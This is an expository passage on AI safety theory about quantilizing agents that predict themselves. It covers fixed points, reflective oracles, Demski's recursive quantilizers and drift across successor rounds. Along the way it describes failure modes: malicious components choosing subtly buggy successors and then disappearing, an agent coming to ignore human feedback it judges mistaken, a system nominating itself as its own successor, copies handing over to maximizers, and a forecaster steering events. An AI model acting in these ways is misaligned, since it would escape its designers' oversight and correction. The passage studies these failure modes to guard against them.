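To score the option "keep quantilizing", an agent has to predict what it will do afterwards, which depends on how it scores its options. If the task ends at a known step, the agent can avoid this circularity by working backwards from its last choice. It can't do this if there is no last step, or if an action's value depends on how likely the agent is to take it. The agent then needs a fixed point, a prediction of its own behaviour that comes true when it uses that prediction to score its options and then applies the quantilizing rule.

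### A choice that depends on itself

Suppose a company's delivery vans all run the same program, which chooses between two roads. Road $a$ is short but gets congested, so it is worth $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the program chooses it. Road $b$ is always worth 0.5. The roads are equally likely under $\nu$ and $q = 0.5$, so whichever road ranks first fills the top half, and the program takes it every time.

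If $p$ is below 0.5, road $a$ is worth more than road $b$, so the program always takes $a$, which makes $p$ equal to 1. If $p$ is above 0.5, the program always takes $b$, which makes $p$ equal to 0. The only consistent value is $p = 0.5$, where the two roads are worth the same and the program can take each one half the time.

This depends on how the program breaks ties. If it ranks tied actions in an arbitrary but fixed order, it takes the same road at every tie, and no value of $p$ is consistent. Dividing the probability in proportion to $\nu$ gives the right answer here only because the roads are equally likely under $\nu$. If $\nu$ gave road $a$ a probability of 0.6, the program would take road $a$ 60% of the time at a tie, and that road would then be worth only 0.4. The program must be able to split a tie in whatever proportion makes the prediction correct.

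The randomness in this example comes from the tie, not from quantilizing. Each road has probability 0.5 under $\nu$, so the cap allows the program to take either road with certainty. A maximizer would face the same problem and also settle at 0.5.

### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which a consistent prediction must exist. Let $S$ be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set of points in finitely many dimensions, where convex means that $S$ contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let $F$ assign to each point $s$ in $S$ a set $F(s)$ of points in $S$. Suppose that $F(s)$ is always nonempty and convex, and that $F$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $s_n$ approaches $s$, and points $t_n$ in $F(s_n)$ approach $t$, then $t$ is in $F(s)$. Then at least one point $s$ in $S$ belongs to $F(s)$.

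For the vans, $S$ is the interval from 0 to 1, and $F(p)$ contains the probabilities with which the program might take road $a$ if it predicts $p$:

$$F(p) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ [0,1] & \text{if } p = 0.5 \\ \{0\} & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The graph runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.5 and continues along the bottom. The diagonal line of correct predictions crosses the vertical part. Breaking ties in a fixed order removes nearly all of the vertical part, including the point where the diagonal crosses it.

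The theorem applies to any quantilizer with finitely many actions whose stated utilities change continuously with the quantilizer's own probabilities. By Taylor's optimality result, the distributions open to a quantilizer are those that maximize stated utility under the $1/q$ cap. If two distributions do this, so does any mixture of them, which gives the convexity the theorem needs. The other conditions also hold, so such a quantilizer has at least one way to predict itself correctly, and the behaviour it predicts respects the cap.

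Without continuity, a consistent value of $p$ may not exist. If road $a$ were a bridge worth 1 while at most half of the vans used it, and worth nothing otherwise, no value of $p$ would be consistent. A prediction of 0.5 or less would send every van over the bridge, and a higher prediction would send none.

Respecting the cap also gives weaker protection when hidden costs depend on the agent's own behaviour. The guarantee still compares the quantilizer with a draw from $\nu$, but it uses the hidden costs that arise while the quantilizer is running. If designers measured those costs while the vans chose roads at random, their measurements may not apply, because the quantilizer can change the traffic.

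### Reflective oracles

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. A program can ask it whether another program returns 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the other program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

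The oracle's random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the one case in which a random answer is allowed.

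Fallenstein and colleagues use this to build maximizers that can reason about one another. To choose between two actions worth $u_1$ and $u_0$, each between 0 and 1, an agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. Suppose there are just two vans, and road $a$ is worth 1 if the other van takes $b$ and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is again $1-p$, so the formula gives $(1.5-p)/2$. This is 0.6 when $p = 0.3$, so the van would be certain to take $a$, and 0.4 when $p = 0.7$, so it would be certain to take $b$. At $p = 0.5$ it is exactly one half, and the oracle's random answers supply the vans' randomness. A quantilizer could use the same answers to rank its actions. With $q = 0.8$, it would take the higher-ranked road with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and $p$ would still be 0.5.

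When agents of this kind interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has some reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver wants to pass on the same side as the other. Both could keep left, both could keep right, or each could choose at random. All three are equilibria, so which one occurs depends on the oracle as well as on what the drivers want.

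Nobody can run a reflective oracle exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that some are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although there is no way to tell how close the guesses are at any point. The paper also applies the oracle to Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, and the oracle provides a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share one oracle, but they consider the assumption sensible for an agent predicting itself.

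An agent that can predict itself can't necessarily reason about self-modification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI has a model of itself but doesn't consider itself part of its environment. It can predict what its policy will do, but its model has no obvious way to represent an action that rewrites the policy.

### Recursive quantilization

So far $\nu$ has stayed fixed while the agent predicted its own behaviour. In 2018, Demski suggested letting the agent learn $\nu$ as well. Designers may believe that their utility function would be accurate enough under some base distribution without knowing which one. Finding that distribution requires a search, and a search tends to exploit errors, so the agent should quantilize the search too. That search needs its own base distribution, and so on without end. Demski proposed learning one distribution that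 would serve at every level. The agent would start out very unsure what was safe, so it would optimize very little and mostly ask people questions. He thought the idea looked fairly hopeless. He worried mainly that people would struggle to say whether a distribution over distributions was safe.

*Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) formalizes this. Each object contains a proposed answer to the designers' task, a value function (the stated utility for the next round), a base distribution over further objects and a fraction $q$. The agent draws three objects, takes the value function from one, the base distribution from another and $q$ from the third, then quantilizes with these to get a new object. A distribution over objects is a fixed point if drawing three objects from it and quantilizing gives the same distribution.

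Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points", so he lets the starting distribution determine which one the agent reaches, if it reaches one at all. Malicious objects in that distribution could exploit this by choosing harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappearing. The designers could then inspect the final distribution without finding the objects that caused the problem.

Demski's revision, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), works with question-answering systems. The agent can ask each system for a base distribution, for a value function or for an answer to the actual task. The procedure is:

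1. People supply an initial base distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way of scoring them.
2. The agent quantilizes, which produces a new distribution over systems.
3. It draws two systems independently from the new distribution, asks one for a value function and the other for a base distribution, and quantilizes again.
4. It repeats step 3 until another round changes nothing.

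The fraction $q$ can stay fixed or come from an extra system. No system judges itself, because each round draws its judges independently. The first round follows human feedback literally, while systems in later rounds are supposed to work out what people meant by it. The full calculation would be far too large, so Demski proposes training a model after each round to imitate the distribution with less computation.

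Demski would also want people to watch the intermediate results and add feedback. That could fail if the agent ran too many rounds on too little feedback, because it might begin to ignore people on important matters where it was sure they were mistaken. He expects that designers would often restart from scratch early in training, with the new feedback included.

If the agent stops when its system no longer changes, the result is consistent but not necessarily good. The discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II* contains a stricter rule, under which the agent continues only if it can safely rule out the current system and all earlier ones, so that every round is an improvement. The rule might also require each round to halve the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 0.01 in the first round, the total over all rounds would stay below 0.02, whereas with a constant chance the total would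 keep growing. But the estimates this rule relies on come from systems chosen in earlier rounds, so one bad estimate could spoil every later round.

### Drift

Demski came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point for this project. One round can multiply the base distribution's probability of a catastrophe, $c$, by up to $1/q$. The output then helps to set the next base distribution, so these factors can multiply across rounds, as they do across steps for a step-level quantilizer. If $c$ is one in a million and $q = 0.1$, the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Better value functions in later rounds might reduce the danger faster than quantilizing increases it, but Demski didn't see how to show that they would.

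Random errors can also spread. A poor value function or a poor base distribution is enough to spoil a round's output. Suppose a share $g$ of the systems is good, and a round produces a good system only when both systems it consults are good. The next share is then $g^2$. Starting from 0.99, it falls to 0.53 after six rounds and below 0.0001 after ten. "Every system is good" is a fixed point, since $1^2 = 1$, but if the share starts even slightly below 1, it falls further each round.

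The design needs a way to correct errors. Suppose instead that each round consults three systems and gets a good result whenever at least two are good. If the current share of good systems is $g$, the next share is $3g^2 - 2g^3$. Starting from 0.6, the share rises to 0.998 after six rounds, but starting from 0.4 it falls to 0.002. The starting points that lead to a given fixed point are its basin of attraction, and designers have to start in the basin of the fixed point at 1.

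Demski suspects that this defeats the usual argument for quantilizing. Many other sets of values are as internally consistent as the intended one, and their basins may be about as large. If one random system in a million lies in the intended basin and ten in a million lie in catastrophic ones, $q$ has to be about one in a million to find the intended basin. The limit on the probability of catastrophe, $c/q$, is then 10, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. Safety would depend mostly on the initial base distribution favouring the right systems.

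One suggested repair is to start from a trusted system and quantilize only over small changes to it. Harmful changes would then need to be rare only among those small changes. But a system could give nearly the same answers as its predecessor while preferring a successor with the opposite values. To rule this out, the measure of closeness would also have to compare the answers of the system's successors, their successors and so on. Each extra generation would make suitable changes harder to sample.

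Demski was also concerned that the agent rebuilds its idea of good reasoning in each round from the principles of the previous round, with no guarantee that these ideas are consistent across rounds. The agent might accept bets in several different rounds that together guarantee it a loss.

A commenter preferred to preserve something simpler through self-modification, such as a rule that the agent returns to a safe baseline policy in any situation not on an approved list. People could lengthen the list over time. The agent would be less useful at first, but the rule would be much easier to specify than human values.

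### What consistency leaves undecided

Even when a fixed point exists, it may not be the only one, the agent may not reach it, and it may not be safe. Suppose copies of an agent can either keep quantilizing or hand over to maximizers. Keeping the rule is worth $p$, the probability that the other copies keep it too, because their joint project works only if they all act alike. Handing over is worth 0.5 regardless. If both options are equally likely under $\nu$ and $q = 0.5$, the fixed points are $p = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0$. At $p = 0$, every copy correctly expects the others to hand over, so it hands over too. The same $U$, $\nu$ and $q$ therefore allow both an agent that always keeps its rule and one that always becomes a maximizer.

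A larger $q$ moderates both extremes. With $q = 0.8$, the fixed points are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375, so the agent hands over at most 62.5% of the time. This limit depends on keeping $\nu$ fixed, which recursive quantilization does not do. For example, a question-answering system might maximize a flawed score and, when asked for a base distribution, give all the probability to itself. Quantilizing from that distribution returns the same system for any value function and any $q$, so the system is a fixed point. A trustworthy system that gave all the probability to itself would also be a fixed point, so this property would not distinguish it from the maximizer. In a review of *Learning Normativity* on the Alignment Forum, Jérémy makes the related point that processes which examine themselves may reach different conclusions.

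Forecasts that influence events have the same problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks a forecasting system how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, so it affects her chance of success. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. The value 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast would produce a still lower probability and a slightly higher forecast a still higher one. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it would produce leads from 0.4 down towards 0.1, and from 0.85 up towards 0.9.

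Heitzig worries that a capable system could steer events by choosing among consistent answers. He proposes that it report a range of probabilities, selected by a rule that people fix in advance. If higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, and announcing a range never pushes the outcome beyond what the individual numbers in it would produce, the range runs from the no-information forecast to the fixed point that forecast leads to. With a no-information forecast of 0.4, the range would be 0.1 to 0.4. A quantilizer with several consistent predictions of itself faces a similar choice, and the quantilizing rule doesn't determine which one it should pick. Reporting a range only partly solves the problem for an agent, because the agent eventually has to act in one particular way.

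Whether an agent reaches a fixed point depends on how it revises its predictions. If the delivery program starts by predicting that it will never take road $a$, and uses each result as its next prediction, it alternates forever between predicting "always" and "never". If it instead predicts the average of all its earlier results, its predicted probability of taking road $a$ converges to 0.5.

A fixed point can be unsafe even if it is unique and certain to be reached. If every quantilizer has the same small chance of building a maximizer, and maximizers build only maximizers, then the only stable outcome is that every agent is a maximizer. A long enough line of successors will reach that outcome.

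Mixing some of the original distribution into every round is one way to limit drift. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies models that repeatedly train on whichever of their own outputs people prefer. In one version of the problem, the model converges to a unique fixed point at a geometric rate if the share of reference data is above a threshold.

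A similar threshold applies to a line of quantilizers in which each takes its base distribution partly from its predecessor's behaviour. Let $w$ be the share that comes from the original $\nu$, and suppose no action is currently more than $r$ times as likely as under $\nu$. After the next round, the largest possible multiple is

$$\frac{w + (1-w)\,r}{q}.$$

If $w$ is greater than $1-q$, this quantity never rises above $w/(q-1+w)$. With $q = 0.1$ and $w = 0.95$, the limit is 19. With the same $q$ and $w = 0.9$, the quantity grows by 9 each round, and an agent choosing among the hundred actions takes action 100 every time from the eleventh round on.

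But if the value function never changes, the repeated rounds have no advantage over a single quantilizer with $q = 1/19$, which does at least as well under the same cap by Taylor's optimality result. The extra rounds help only if the systems get better at judging one another, and the agent must also keep mixing in $\nu$ after it becomes able to change the mixture.
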